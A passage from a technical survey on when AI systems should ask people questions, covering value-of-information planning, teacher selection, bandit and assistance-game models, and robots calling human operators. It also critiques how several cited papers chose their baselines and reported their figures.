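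Where Freedman and colleagues state the discount factor for these experiments, it is 0.99, which makes all future recommendations together worth about 100 of today's. Perfect knowledge of $a$ is therefore worth at most 10.7. Each question takes the place of a recommendation worth 6.2, so asking two questions would lose more than perfect knowledge of $a$ could gain.

No single answer from any of the professors could settle which conference is better. Even an answer from the professor with β = 1 in the earlier example would add only 0.016 per recommendation, or 1.6 in total. The system should accept that it may be recommending the slightly worse conference.

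### Choosing whom to ask

When teachers differ in both reliability and cost, the most reliable one isn't always the best to ask. In the three-ticket example, the customer is right 90% of the time and each question costs 0.05. Suppose the software can instead ask the customer's colleagues, who are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, and cost 0.01 each.

| Whom the software asks | Value of asking once | Value of the best stopping rule | Average number of questions |
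|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | 0.85 | 0.866 | 2.4 |
| Colleagues | 0.69 | 0.874 | 9.3 |

A one-step rule asks the customer, because a single colleague's answer gives little information. But software that keeps asking colleagues until one flight leads by four answers does slightly better than it could by asking only the customer. As with repeated questions to one customer, this advantage depends on mistakes in the answers being independent.

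Freedman and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work that picks the most rational teacher, and with Barnett and colleagues' rule, which looks only one question ahead and leaves out query costs.

They also describe a risk in rating teachers. Estimates of β may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and a biased estimate would lead the system to stop asking some groups. The model's assumption that all teachers share one utility function makes this worse. If a professor values theory papers more than the other teachers do, the model can only treat the disagreement as error. The professor may then get a low β, and the system will consult them less.

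The system also needs an estimate of each β before it can choose. Freedman and colleagues tested their estimation method on two simulated teachers with β of 0.01 and 1, and reported a mean squared error of 0.061, whose square root gives a typical error of about 0.25. That is small enough to tell the two teachers apart, but far too large to measure a β of 0.01.

(The paper also gives bounds on how many queries a system needs, but they can't be right as stated. For ten correct answers from a teacher who is right 90% of the time, at 95% confidence, the upper bound is about 1.2 queries.)

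### How well does Active Teacher Selection do?

Active Teacher Selection (ATS) is Freedman and colleagues' planner for this POMDP. It uses POMCPOW, the tree search that keeps a weighted belief at each branch. When a simulation reaches a new point in the tree, ATS finishes it by repeatedly pulling the arm that looks best under the belief there. This worked better than finishing with random arms or random actions. Finishing randomly tends to undervalue questions, as in the booking example.

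The researchers ran each method 25 times on 20 versions of the conference problem, for 1,000 steps. They compared ATS with a method that acted at random, one that recommended random conferences without asking anything, and an explore-then-commit method. They did not include a UCB baseline. The explore-then-commit method explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimated the utilities by inverting the Boltzmann formula, and then recommended the conference that looked best.

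ATS earned the highest discounted reward and made the most accurate estimates of the utilities. It asked fewer questions than explore-then-commit at first, but kept asking occasionally throughout. It had no clear advantage in finding the best conference, since explore-then-commit with 100 or 200 steps recommended that conference about as often.

The difference in reward is less impressive than it looks, because the schedules were long for a discount factor of 0.99, which puts 39% of the total weight on the first 50 steps and 87% on the first 200. The shortest schedule tested explored for 50 steps. If half of those steps are questions, as the paper's pseudocode specifies, then in the example with conferences worth 6.6, 5.6 and 3.2 this schedule earns about 501 in total, even if it recommends the best conference every time after exploring. Recommending conferences at random forever earns 513.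 Exploring for 20 steps could earn up to 587, so shorter schedules would have made a harder test.

The choice of teacher is a bigger problem, because the paper lists the intermediate professor, with β = 0.01, as the baseline's source of answers. In 200 steps the baseline would get about 33 answers on each pair of paper types, but it would need about 40,000 to measure a gap to within one unit. Its estimate of a gap would have a standard error of about 35, while the true gaps in the example are at most 7. Even for the widest gap, between applications and theory, the majority of the answers would favour the correct type only about 58% of the time.

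The other two professors wouldn't have helped. The inversion formula divides by β, so it can't be used with the professor whose β is 0. The professor with β = 50 almost never contradicts himself, so the formula gives an infinite gap. ATS could consult all three professors, and its belief covered a limited set of possible utility functions that included the true one.

Explore-then-commit found the best conference as often as ATS did, which is surprising if its answers were barely better than coin tosses. The appendices list no other β for the baseline. In the pseudocode, the baseline draws a teacher at random, but in the main text it asks only the selected one. Because the published description leaves unclear what the baseline did, the comparison is weak evidence that planning beats a fixed schedule. A better test would give the fixed schedule the same belief as ATS and let it ask the reliable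 professor.

Another comparison better isolates the effect of choosing the teacher, because both versions use the same planner. When ATS could decide when to ask but got a random professor, it earned less reward than when it could also choose the professor, and it usually failed to find the best conference. Choosing the teacher therefore matters in this problem, though the problem is extreme. Two of the three professors are almost useless, so a random professor is right only about two-thirds of the time. If the system doesn't know who answered, a comparison query that would yield one bit from the reliable professor yields about 0.08 bits.

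The researchers also tested how ATS responds to query costs by setting the professors' costs to 1, 2 and 3 and then scaling them up. As the costs rose, ATS asked less often, took longer to find the best conference, and earned slightly less reward.

### Tests as teachers

In Freedman and colleagues' other experiment, the teachers are COVID-19 tests. The arms are vaccine A, vaccine B and no vaccine, and the items are a patient's symptoms, worth 8 for none, 3 for a cough and 0.5 for a fever. The arms have expected utilities of 7.5, 5.75 and 5.0, respectively. The system can either treat a patient or use one of three tests, which are, in order of increasing accuracy and price, a symptom survey, an antigen test and an RT-PCR test.

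ATS found the best vaccine with few tests. Explore-then-commit also found it, but tested too much. A method that picked vaccines at random and never tested anyone received slightly more reward than ATS, but did not learn which vaccine was best.

Not testing therefore scored better on the measure that ATS is designed to maximize. This doesn't prove that ATS tested too much, because an optimal planner plans for the average over its belief and can lose on a single problem. But the result does show that the reward left out the main purpose of a trial, which is to help people treated after it ends. A designer who wants the system to find the best vaccine should include those people in the reward.

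The numbers in this case also need checking. The paper estimates the tests at $1.20, $42 and $62 and scales these prices by 0.05, which gives costs of 0.06, 2.1 and 3.1, but the costs it lists are ten times smaller. The listed β values of 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54 correspond to tests that are right 59%, 79% and 93% of the time if the two outcomes differ by 1. But "no symptoms" and "fever" differ by 7.5 on the listed scale, and at that distance even the survey would be right 94% of the time. If the experiment used the listed values, its tests were both cheaper and more accurate than the prices and error rates behind those values imply.

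### Timing questions when the budget is fixed

Sometimes the system has a fixed number of questions and only has to decide when to use them. *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) studies a system with one budget for pulling arms and another for questions. Each pull returns several numbers. If the arms are radiotherapy plans, for example, the numbers might be how many cancer cells a plan destroys and how much healthy tissue it damages. The system observes these numbers but not how the person weighs them, so it asks the person to compare two possible results. When both budgets run out, it picks the arm it estimates is best, and it is evaluated only on that choice.

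The researchers first tested simple schedules on randomly generated problems with a simulated decision-maker:

| When the system asks | How often it names the best arm |
|---|---|
| After all the pulls | 67.80% |
| Before any pulls | 72.70% |
| At regular intervals | 75.07% |
| Never, because it already knows the utility function | 83.29% |

Asking at the end is worst because the system must first study every arm that anyone might prefer, which leaves too few pulls for the ones this person likes. Asking at the start avoids this, but the system doesn't yet know what the arms can deliver, so it asks about unrealistic results. If the questions are spread out, the system can use what it learns about the arms to choose its questions, and use the answers to choose which arms to pull. Delaying a question can help here because every pull reveals something that can improve the next question. It never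 helps in Krueger and colleagues' problem, where pulling an arm without asking reveals nothing.

Reymond and colleagues' method, Monte-Carlo Bayesian Utility Learning (MCBUL), plans when to ask and when to act using a tree search based on POMCP. Each simulation draws a possible set of arms and a utility function, runs until the remaining budgets are used up, and ends with a score, such as how confident the system would be in its final choice.

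With 100,000 simulations per decision, MCBUL identified the best arm 78.38% of the time on a set of 30 problems, compared with 74.48% when the system asked at regular intervals and 85.26% when it knew the utility function. Planning when to ask therefore closed about 36% of the gap between asking at regular intervals and knowing the utility function. MCBUL outperformed the regular schedule on all 30 problems.

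How MCBUL scored its simulations also mattered. With a simpler score that recorded only whether the simulated system picked the right arm, MCBUL beat the regular schedule on only 73% of the problems, even with a million simulations. The tests used only two objectives and a utility function that was their weighted sum, and the researchers expect the method to struggle with many arms or objectives. MCBUL puts no penalty on asking questions, so it also can't show when a system should leave some of them unasked.

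### Asking when the answer can't matter

A language model can recognize that information is missing without working out whether the decision depends on it. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with problems such as choosing an apartment for a group when one person's preference is missing. If the same apartment is best whatever that person prefers, the model should choose it. If the best choice depends on the missing preference, the model should ask. If no apartment meets the group's requirements, asking about preferences can't help, so the model should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements.

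Each problem has a twin that looks similar but needs the other kind of response, so a model can't do well by always asking or always acting. An exact solver determines the right answers. Across 4,320 problems, half of which called for action, the models' mistakes were lopsided:

| Model | Errors when it should act | Errors when it should ask or propose a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 303 (14.0%) | 18 (0.8%) |
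| Claude Sonnet 5 | 468 (21.7%) | 83 (3.8%) |

Under both the benchmark and EVOI, asking is a mistake when one action is best in every case, because no answer could change the decision. The benchmark also requires a question whenever no single action is best in every case, even if choosing wrongly would hardly matter. This rule is more debatable, because some of those questions might not be worth asking under EVOI.

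Dai and colleagues found instead that models often commit too early, perhaps because the tasks differed. Their models faced vague requests from a simulated user, whereas Li and colleagues' models had precise problems with one visible gap, which may be enough to prompt a question. Li and colleagues' models may also have made some errors because they failed to work out that one action was best in every case. They did worse on stable matching and object allocation, which take more calculation, than on apartments and meetings.

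On a subset of the problems, GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response 92.6% of the time with the original prompts, 94.6% when the prompt spelled out what an answer had to contain, and 97.6% when the prompt also requested evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. Requesting this evidence is close to having the model calculate the EVOI before it decides whether to ask. In a separate test, a reminder about when to intervene helped only a little once the prompt had spelled out the answer's contents.

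### Who loses when the system doesn't ask

EVOI averages over the system's belief, so it can justify asking nothing even when this serves some people very badly. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model the problem with two groups of users. For example, an assistant might have to get ten features of an email right, such as length and greeting. One group mostly wants long, polite emails and the other short, direct ones, but on each feature a user departs from their group's taste with probability $p$. The assistant can ask about any feature. The user's utility is the number of features the assistant gets right minus the number of questions it asks, so a question is worthwhile only for what it reveals about the other features.

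If the groups are equally large, the expected utility of asking nothing is 5. With $p = 0.1$, asking one question raises it to 7.38, because the answer usually reveals the user's group. With $p = 0.4$, asking one question lowers it to 4.68. For ten features, asking one question leaves expected utility unchanged when $p = 1/3$.

Now suppose that 90% of users belong to the first group and $p = 0.1$. Writing every email in the first group's style gives an average utility of 8.2. Even a question that identified the user's group with certainty would give only 8.1, so the assistant doesn't ask. Users in the first group then have an average utility of 9, while the other 10% have an average of 1.

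A designer can give more weight to users who do badly. Park and colleagues show that as this weight increases, the best number of questions rises at first but can fall back to zero when the weight on the worst-off users is extreme. In their model, a question lowers a user's utility as much as a wrong feature does. Asking about everything therefore leaves every user with a utility of zero, and asking fewer questions can't protect every user from an equally bad result.

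The researchers also used real data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The system had to predict whether each kind was among a person's top two, and each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong prediction. With no extra weight on the worst-off, four questions were best. As that weight increased, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten.

Asking one or two questions was no better than asking none. Asking became worthwhile only at three questions, so a system using a one-step rule with the same question order would not have asked any. Boutilier's objection to such rules can therefore apply to ordinary tastes as well as to constructed examples.

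### Robots that call for help

Real people also take time to respond, and their help isn't always useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to decide when to call a remote operator while exploring difficult terrain. They describe the task as a POMDP whose hidden state includes whether the operator's help would be useful. At each step the robot either carries on or sends an alert, and the operator can respond by marking a point for it to drive to.

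The robot uses a neural network to summarize its recent history instead of computing a belief. The researchers trained this network on recorded missions to estimate the long-term value of each action and to predict how much progress the robot would make with and without help. The designers chose the rewards themselves and did not measure a query cost. Ordinary progress earned a reward of 1, and an alert that led to useful help earned between 6 and 11. An alert received a penalty of 1 if it brought no useful help, or if nobody answered it and the robot turned out not to need help. How readily the robot asks depends on these values, and different ones could have made it ask much more or much less often.

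In simulation, the learned policy did better than both a rule that sent an alert whenever the robot seemed stuck and LinUCB, a version of UCB that takes the current situation into account.

| Method | Area explored, expert operators (m²) | Area explored, novice operators (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck-robot rule | 199.0 | 189.7 |
| LinUCB | 224.3 | 205.8 |
| Learned policy without the extra predictions | 220.2 | 198.6 |
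| Full learned policy | 232.0 | 217.0 |

Without the extra predictions, the policy that accounted for future steps explored slightly less area than LinUCB, a bandit algorithm that considers only the immediate result. The predictions alone weren't enough either, since a rule that applied fixed thresholds to them explored 218.6 and 205.4 m². LinUCB couldn't learn during the test because the researchers had fixed its parameters beforehand.

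Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking the objects it had detected. The robot explored 678 m² on average with the learned policy, against 596 m² with the stuck-robot rule and 569 m² with no alerts. The learned policy also sent fewer alerts than the stuck-robot rule (10.7 against 17.0), and a larger share of them led to useful help (63% against 47%). The study didn't include a test of LinUCB with real operators, so its results don't show whether a simpler learned rule would have worked as well.

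The operators reported the heaviest workload when the robot never asked for help, scoring it 51.5, compared with 43.8 for the stuck-robot rule and 39.5 for the learned policy. Without alerts, they had to keep watching the robot in case it got into trouble. A well-timed question can therefore save a person the effort of checking whether the system needs them, a benefit that a designer would miss by counting only the effort of answering.

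## People who teach, and people still learning what they like

The response models so far assume that a person's answers are noisy, with errors that depend only on the question and a fixed utility function. This assumption often fails because some people choose their answers to influence the system, and others change their answers as they learn what they like.

### Answering to steer the system

Suppose a music service uses Thompson sampling to choose between two songs. A listener enjoys song A on 40% of plays and song B on 20%, and the service starts with no information about either. It plays A at a bad moment, and the listener doesn't enjoy it. The probability that the service plays A next drops to one third if the listener honestly presses "dislike" and rises to two thirds if they press "like". A listener who prefers A to B should therefore press "like", even though they didn't enjoy A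 this time.

Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, call this listener a planning teacher. A naive teacher simply reports each experience. The researchers write the planning teacher's problem as an MDP:

| Part | What it is for the teacher |
|---|---|
| State | All the questions and answers so far, including the question now being asked |
| Action | The answer |
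| Transition | The algorithm updates its estimates and picks the next question |
| Reward | How good the option in the next question is |

This reverses Boutilier's arrangement, because the person now plans and the system is the environment. The problem is an MDP rather than a POMDP because the model assumes the teacher knows both their own utility function and how the algorithm works. In the example, "like" makes the next play worth 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.33 to the listener, and "dislike" makes it worth 0.27.

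False answers can also help when the algorithm generalizes from one option to its neighbours. In one of the paper's examples, ten options lie in a row with two peaks of different heights, and the algorithm first asks about an option that has a 6% chance of success. The honest answer is almost always no, but the best answer is yes because it makes the algorithm more likely to look near the higher peak next.

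### Recognizing a teacher

After ten likes in a row for song A, a service that takes the listener's answers at face value would estimate that the listener enjoys A on 92% of plays, when the true figure is 40%. This error is harmless if the service only has to choose between A and B, but harmful if it uses the estimate to decide whether to sell the listener a concert ticket.

Peltola and colleagues fix this by changing the response model. Their learner assumes that the teacher picks each answer by the Boltzmann formula, but applies the formula to the long-term value of giving that answer instead of the utility of the option in the question. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer which utility function would make a teacher who plans ahead answer this way.

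Their two-arm case shows how much planning can help. A planning teacher always says yes to the better arm and no to the worse one. If the teacher never makes mistakes, a single yes to song A or no to song B proves that A is better, so the service can rank the two songs after playing only one. With honest answers, it would need to play each song about 27 times to have a 95% chance of ranking them correctly.

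The answer shows only which song is better, not the 40% or the 20%, so this learner can't tell how good song A is either. A less reliable teacher also provides less information. If the listener gives the helpful answer 80% of the time, one answer leaves a 20% chance that the service has the order wrong.

A learner can also wrongly assume that it is being taught. Suppose the listener is honest, but the service assumes a perfect planning teacher. If the service plays A first, the listener answers "dislike" 60% of the time, and the service concludes with certainty that B is better. If it plays B first, the listener answers "like" 20% of the time, which leads to the same mistake. Averaged over the two starting songs, the service picks the wrong song 40% of the time, and its certainty prevents it from correcting the mistake.

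Peltola and colleagues guard against this with a mixture model. If $p_N$ is the probability of an answer from a naive teacher and $p_P$ its probability from a planning teacher, the learner uses

$$(1-\alpha)\,p_N + \alpha\,p_P,$$

and learns the weight $\alpha$ from the person's answers along with their utilities. Suppose the service knows that one song has a rate of 40% and the other 20%, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A "dislike" for song A now has a probability of 0.3 if A is better and 0.9 if B is better, so the chance that A is better falls to 25% instead of zero, and later answers can still correct the mistake.

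(The model stops after one layer of reasoning. The learner models the teacher, but it assumes that the teacher is planning for an ordinary learner that takes answers literally. In the two-song case this makes no difference, because the same answers are best for both kinds of learner.)

### Teaching in simulations and with people

The researchers tested this with a word-guessing task. In each of 100 simulated runs, the learner chose from 100 words and asked up to 30 times whether a word was relevant to a hidden target. The teachers planned one question ahead.

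A learner that took the answers literally did much better with a planning teacher than with a naive one, and a learner that modelled the planning did better still. But a learner that expected planning and got a naive teacher did much worse than one that took the answers literally. The mixture model performed about as well as the correct model with both kinds of teacher. Results improved further when teachers planned three or four questions ahead.

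According to the paper's NeurIPS review summary (2019), reviewers wanted a better intuitive account of why false answers help, and under what conditions. The simulations' design suggests part of an explanation. An unrelated word had only about a 2% chance of an honest yes, so a naive teacher said no to nearly everything and the learner couldn't tell a near miss from a hopeless guess. A planning teacher can say yes to the near miss. Teaching a literal learner brought a smaller gain in a version with more relevant words, where honest answers were more informative.

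Ten students and researchers then played the teacher. Each helped the system look for 20 target words, with 15 yes-or-no questions per word, once with a literal learner and once with the mixture model. The order was random and the participants didn't know which system they were using. The mixture model found relevant words faster, and after 12 questions the difference in total reward was significant (p < 0.01). (For this study the system picked its questions with Bayes-UCB, a relative of UCB1, to make the sequence of questions less variable.)

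The instructions told participants to help the system find the target as fast as possible, and those who did it quickly could earn an extra cinema ticket. The study therefore shows that a system can make use of teaching when people have a reason to teach. It is weaker evidence about people using a music app while doing the dishes. Teaching also requires the person to predict how the system will use an answer, so, as the researchers point out, a system that is easy to understand may also be easier to learn from.

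### When people don't know what they like

A planning teacher knows their own utility function, but someone arranging a new desk may not. They try the monitor on the left for a few days, then on the right, and a robot that treats each arrangement as a considered preference will draw the wrong conclusions.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who is still learning what they like. In each round, the person suggests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and the person receives the reward.

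| | Person sees it | Robot sees it |
|---|---|---|
| The suggested arm | Yes | Yes |
| The arm the robot pulls | Yes | Yes |
| The reward | Yes | No |
| The arms' true averages | No | No |

The robot must therefore learn about the rewards from the suggestions of someone who is learning about them too.

If the person already knows what they like and only makes random slips, the robot can easily help by pulling whichever arm they have suggested most often. With the two machines that pay 0.6 and 0.5, a person who picks the better one 60% of the time would lose 40 over 1,000 rounds playing alone. With the robot, Chan and colleagues' bound puts the total expected loss at about 5, however long the game lasts.

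The same rule can fail when the person is learning. Suppose the old desk layout is reliably worth 0.5, while a new one is worth 1 on 60% of days and 0 on the rest. The person tries the new layout first and has a bad day. Its average so far is 0, so they return to the old one and keep suggesting it. The robot follows them (if it breaks ties in favour of the latest suggestion), and neither tries the new layout again. This happens at least 40% of the time, and the pair then loses an average of 0.1 a day from then on. One unlucky day affects every later suggestion, so the person's mistakes are no longer independent and don't average out.

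Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can avoid this under a fairly weak condition: the person must suggest the arm with the best average to date more often than any other arm. The robot then tries every arm occasionally, and less often over time, and otherwise pulls the arm the person has suggested most. The forced trials give the person the experience they would have missed, and the average loss per round shrinks to zero.

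### Why a poor learner can make a good partner

One simple strategy is to stay with an arm after a success and switch after a failure. With the two machines, a person who follows only this rule spends just 56% of the time on the better one. They lose about 44 over 1,000 rounds, hardly less than the 50 they would lose by choosing at random.

The same person is an ideal partner for a robot when the rewards are simply success or failure. If the robot pulls arm A and the person suggests A again, the pull succeeded, and if they suggest another arm, it failed. A bandit algorithm normally lacks a reward signal in preference elicitation, but here the robot can work out every reward from the person's suggestions. It can then run any bandit algorithm, so the team can do as well as the best possible strategy for an ordinary bandit.

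Someone who uses Thompson sampling learns much better alone, but their suggestions are partly random, and the robot can't tell whether a suggestion came from a good result or a lucky draw. A person who learns better alone can therefore be harder to help. Chan and colleagues also show that the robot can't reliably identify the best arm unless the suggestions carry enough information about it. With four arms, the robot needs at least 0.8 bits of information to be wrong at most 10% of the time.

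They tested five learning strategies in simulated games with four arms and 50 rounds. For each strategy, they trained a neural network to act as the robot. The table shows how much the robot's help added to the total reward.

| How the person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes they know what they like |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
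| Stay after a success, switch after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| A noisy form of UCB, meant to resemble people | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The stay-or-switch strategy gained the most from help. Its regret with help was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without help. The Gittins index did slightly worse with help than without. The researchers attribute this to imperfect training, since a perfect robot could at least copy the person. Across 12 variants of the strategies, the team's regret tended to be lower when the first five suggestions carried more information about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82).

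A robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no robot for four of the five strategies. For three of them, its belief was also further from the truth after only five suggestions than at the start. Assuming the wrong learning strategy could also do harm. But a robot trained for the strategy in the first row helped all four imperfect learners, so it may be a reasonable default when nobody knows how a person learns.

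In another version, the robot chose each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one. The trained robot first tried the arms so the person could learn about them, then watched what the person chose, and finally pulled the arm that seemed best. Letting the person choose is a way of asking what they prefer, and the robot asked late because someone who has tried nothing can say little about what they like. By contrast, in Krueger and colleagues' model, where each look shows the true reward, the system should do all its looking at the start.

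The repair keeps the POMDP but adds the person's experience to its hidden state. In these games, the hidden state then includes both the arms' true averages and the number of successes the person has seen on each arm. All the evidence comes from simulated people who followed textbook strategies, and the robot usually knew which strategy each one used, so a designer would still have to find out how real people learn.

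### When both sides plan

In Peltola and colleagues' model, the teacher plans around a fixed algorithm, while Chan and colleagues' robot plans around a person who learns in a fixed way. In an assistance game, the person and the robot each plan with the other in mind. Both want the same reward, but only the person knows the utility function.

In general, cooperation between players with private information is far harder to solve than a POMDP. Each player has to form beliefs about what the other has seen as well as about the world, and a policy may have to give an action for every possible private history. With only two actions and two possible observations per step, each player has about 2 billion possible policies for five steps and $9 \times 10^{18}$ for six. The general problem, called a decentralized POMDP, is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the size of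 the problem.

Assistance games avoid the worst of this because, as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, the only private information is the utility function, which the person learns at the start. After that, both players see everything that happens, so the person can work out the system's belief, and the pair can base their plans on that belief and the visible state of the world. This allows the reduction described earlier to a single POMDP, with its enormous number of rules for the person.

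The paper also gives a small example of why the person should teach. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and each staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so staples are slightly better. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is somewhere below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they get only 1.00, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own choice and gains 4.1 from the robot's. The person does best by making one of each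 whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a faster way to solve such games. Each plan the program considers specifies how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions. Since the person knows their own utility function, the program can calculate their best action for each possible utility function and skip all the other rules they might follow. In a cooking game with three possible recipes, this cut the solving time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds.

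The solutions involve some surprising signals, such as doing nothing. In one game, the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. If they want soup, they start on the tomatoes. If they want a sandwich, they wait a turn, because preparing bread or meat would fit both recipes. The robot infers that they want a sandwich, since they would have started on the tomatoes if they wanted soup. This works only if both sides understand the signal, and a real cook may pause for another reason, such as looking for a knife.

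In tests with four recipes, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the simulated person taught this way, even with Boltzmann errors. The figure fell to about 70% when the person ignored the robot but made no errors, and to about 40% when the person ignored the robot and made errors. A small pilot study found some encouraging signs that people do teach robots like this, but the researchers call it very preliminary.

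### Fixing the person's policy

The simplest way to avoid planning for both the system and the person is to fix the person's policy in advance. If the probability of each of their actions depends only on the visible situation and their utility function, the system can treat the person as part of the environment. Their actions are then observations, their policy is the response model, and the game is an ordinary POMDP in which the system chooses only its own actions. *AssistanceZero* calls the system's best policy in such a game a best response.

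Boutilier's elicitation problem can be seen as an assistance game of this kind, with a person who answers questions at fixed error rates. This model leaves out any change in the person's behaviour in response to the system. If the fixed policy describes someone who acts as though the robot weren't there, a robot that responds to it will miss what the person means by one paperclip and one staple. A policy fitted to how people behave around the robot would capture some of their teaching, but it may go out of date as people get used to the robot.

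Other work keeps some of the interaction but plans less of it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that even the faster update is too slow to run while a robot is helping someone, so it seeks a response that needs only one round of reasoning about what the person meant to convey. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* shows how the person and the assistant can each learn a near-optimal policy without a central planner. The method uses diminishing returns (submodularity) to avoid searching an exponential number of joint policies.

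Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an assistant together with a second neural network that stood in for the person. Only the stand-in's input specified the goal, such as whether to collect lemons or plums, and both networks received the same reward. In one experiment, the stand-in scored 4.0 alone and the pair scored 4.6. When each of the stand-in's moves carried a penalty of 0.4, it scored only 1.2 alone, but the pair scored 3.6, of which the assistant collected 3.2. So under the penalty, the stand-in did just enough to show the assistant what to collect. In some settings the assistant learned to ask questions, although the researchers hadn't programmed any. Real users also scored significantly higher with a trained assistant than alone.

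### Biased choices and faulty memories

People who know what they want may still misjudge their chances or forget what they have seen. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates a person who feels losses more strongly than gains and misjudges probabilities, as prospect theory describes. A robot sees what kind of result each pull brings but not its value. It infers the values from the person's choices, corrects for the bias, and picks the arm itself.

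| Which arm is better on average | Unbiased UCB | Biased person alone | Person and robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risky one | 100.4 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| The safe one | 155.9 | 161.4 | 159.2 |

When the risky arm was better, the robot closed only about 12% of the gap to the unbiased algorithm, even though it knew the exact form of the bias, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safe arm was better, the bias helped, and correcting it lowered the return. The test also treats caution purely as a mistake. If the person really minds a loss that much, their caution is part of their utility function, and a robot that corrects it no longer serves them.

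*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who choose well given what they remember, but whose memories fade. A simulated person sees an object at one end of a maze and must walk to the matching object at the other end. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability $\theta$. With $\theta = 0$, the person looks once and goes straight to the goal. At 0.4 they look for longer, at 0.7 they go back to check, and at 1 they guess without looking.

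When someone walks back to look again, the researchers' program uses this as evidence about the person's memory, though the person might seem not to know which object they want. The program keeps weighted particles for both $\theta$ and what the person currently remembers. Within 45 steps, its average error in estimating $\theta$ had fallen by 90%.

The researchers then let an assistant stay silent, take a small penalty to remind the person of what they had seen, or take a larger one to tell them where to go. The trained assistant rarely interrupted people with good memories. It often reminded moderately forgetful people, usually just before they had to choose a direction, and gave directions to those who would immediately forget a reminder. All the users were simulated, and the program knew the maze and how their memories faded, except for the value of $\theta$.

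## Testing a method against UCB and other baselines

A planner takes more work to build than a simple rule, so its designer should show that the extra work is worthwhile. Designers usually do this by comparing the planner with simpler methods, known as baselines. But a claim such as "our planner beats UCB" may mean little, because the two methods usually differ in several ways and any of them could explain the result.

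### What each baseline tests

| Baseline | What a win over it can show |
|---|---|
| Ask nothing and decide from the prior | The answers are worth more than the questions cost |
| Random questions | Choosing the questions carefully helps |
| Fixed schedule | Using the answers to decide when to stop helps |
| Explore-then-commit | Continuing to learn after an initial period helps |
| UCB | The method explores better than a rule that adds a bonus for little-tried options |
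| Thompson sampling | The method explores better than random draws from the belief |
| One-step EVOI | Looking past the next question helps |
| True utilities known from the start | No method should win; the gap shows how much there is left to gain |

Comparing a method with a baseline isolates the effect of one feature only if the two are otherwise the same. If a planner has a good prior and the one-step rule has none, the planner may perform better because of its prior, even if looking ahead made no difference.

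### One planner, several possible gaps

In the three-ticket booking example, the best policy asks until one flight leads by two answers. A natural baseline asks a fixed number of questions and then makes the best booking.

| Questions | Books the customer's preferred flight | Reward net of cost | Planner's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Never (books the flexible ticket) | 0.600 | 0.266 |
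| Always 1 | 90.0% | 0.850 | 0.016 |
| Always 3 | 97.2% | 0.822 | 0.044 |
| Always 5 | 99.1% | 0.741 | 0.125 |
| Planner (2.44 on average) | 98.8% | 0.866 | |

A paper that compared the software with only the five-question schedule could report an advantage of 0.125, almost eight times the advantage over the best schedule. Both figures are correct, but only the smaller one measures what the software gains by reacting to the answers, because the extra 0.109 comes from using a bad schedule as the baseline.

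Software given each customer's type would earn 1, while software that asks nothing earns 0.60. The planner closes 66.5% of that gap, and asking a single question closes 62.5%.

Detecting an advantage of 0.016 also takes a large test. The one-question schedule earns 0.95 from a customer when it books the right flight and loses 0.05 when it books the wrong one, so its average is noisy. For the planner's advantage to be twice its standard error, a tester would need about 1,700 simulated customers per method, or about 1,100 if both methods face the same customers and receive the same answers. By the same calculation, six customers per method would be enough to detect the planner's advantage over the five-question schedule.

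The tester also has to retune the baseline whenever the query cost changes. At a cost of 0.01 per question, the planner earns 0.963. The one-question schedule, which was best at a cost of 0.05, earns 0.890, while a three-question schedule earns 0.942. Keeping the one-question schedule would make the planner's advantage look more than three times as large as it is.

### Giving UCB the same information

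UCB1 needs a reward after every choice, so a tester must decide what reward to give it. Suppose each customer makes one trip and the software receives the utility afterwards. UCB1 then learns that the two flights are worth 0.5 on average and the flexible ticket 0.6, and it settles on the flexible ticket. In this test, beating UCB1 is no harder than beating a rule that never asks the customer anything.

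A more interesting test has the same customer make ten identical trips. The planner can ask questions at 0.05 each but never observes the utility of a trip, while UCB1 observes the utility of every trip but can't ask questions.

| Method | Sees utilities | Knows the customer types | Can ask | Total over ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
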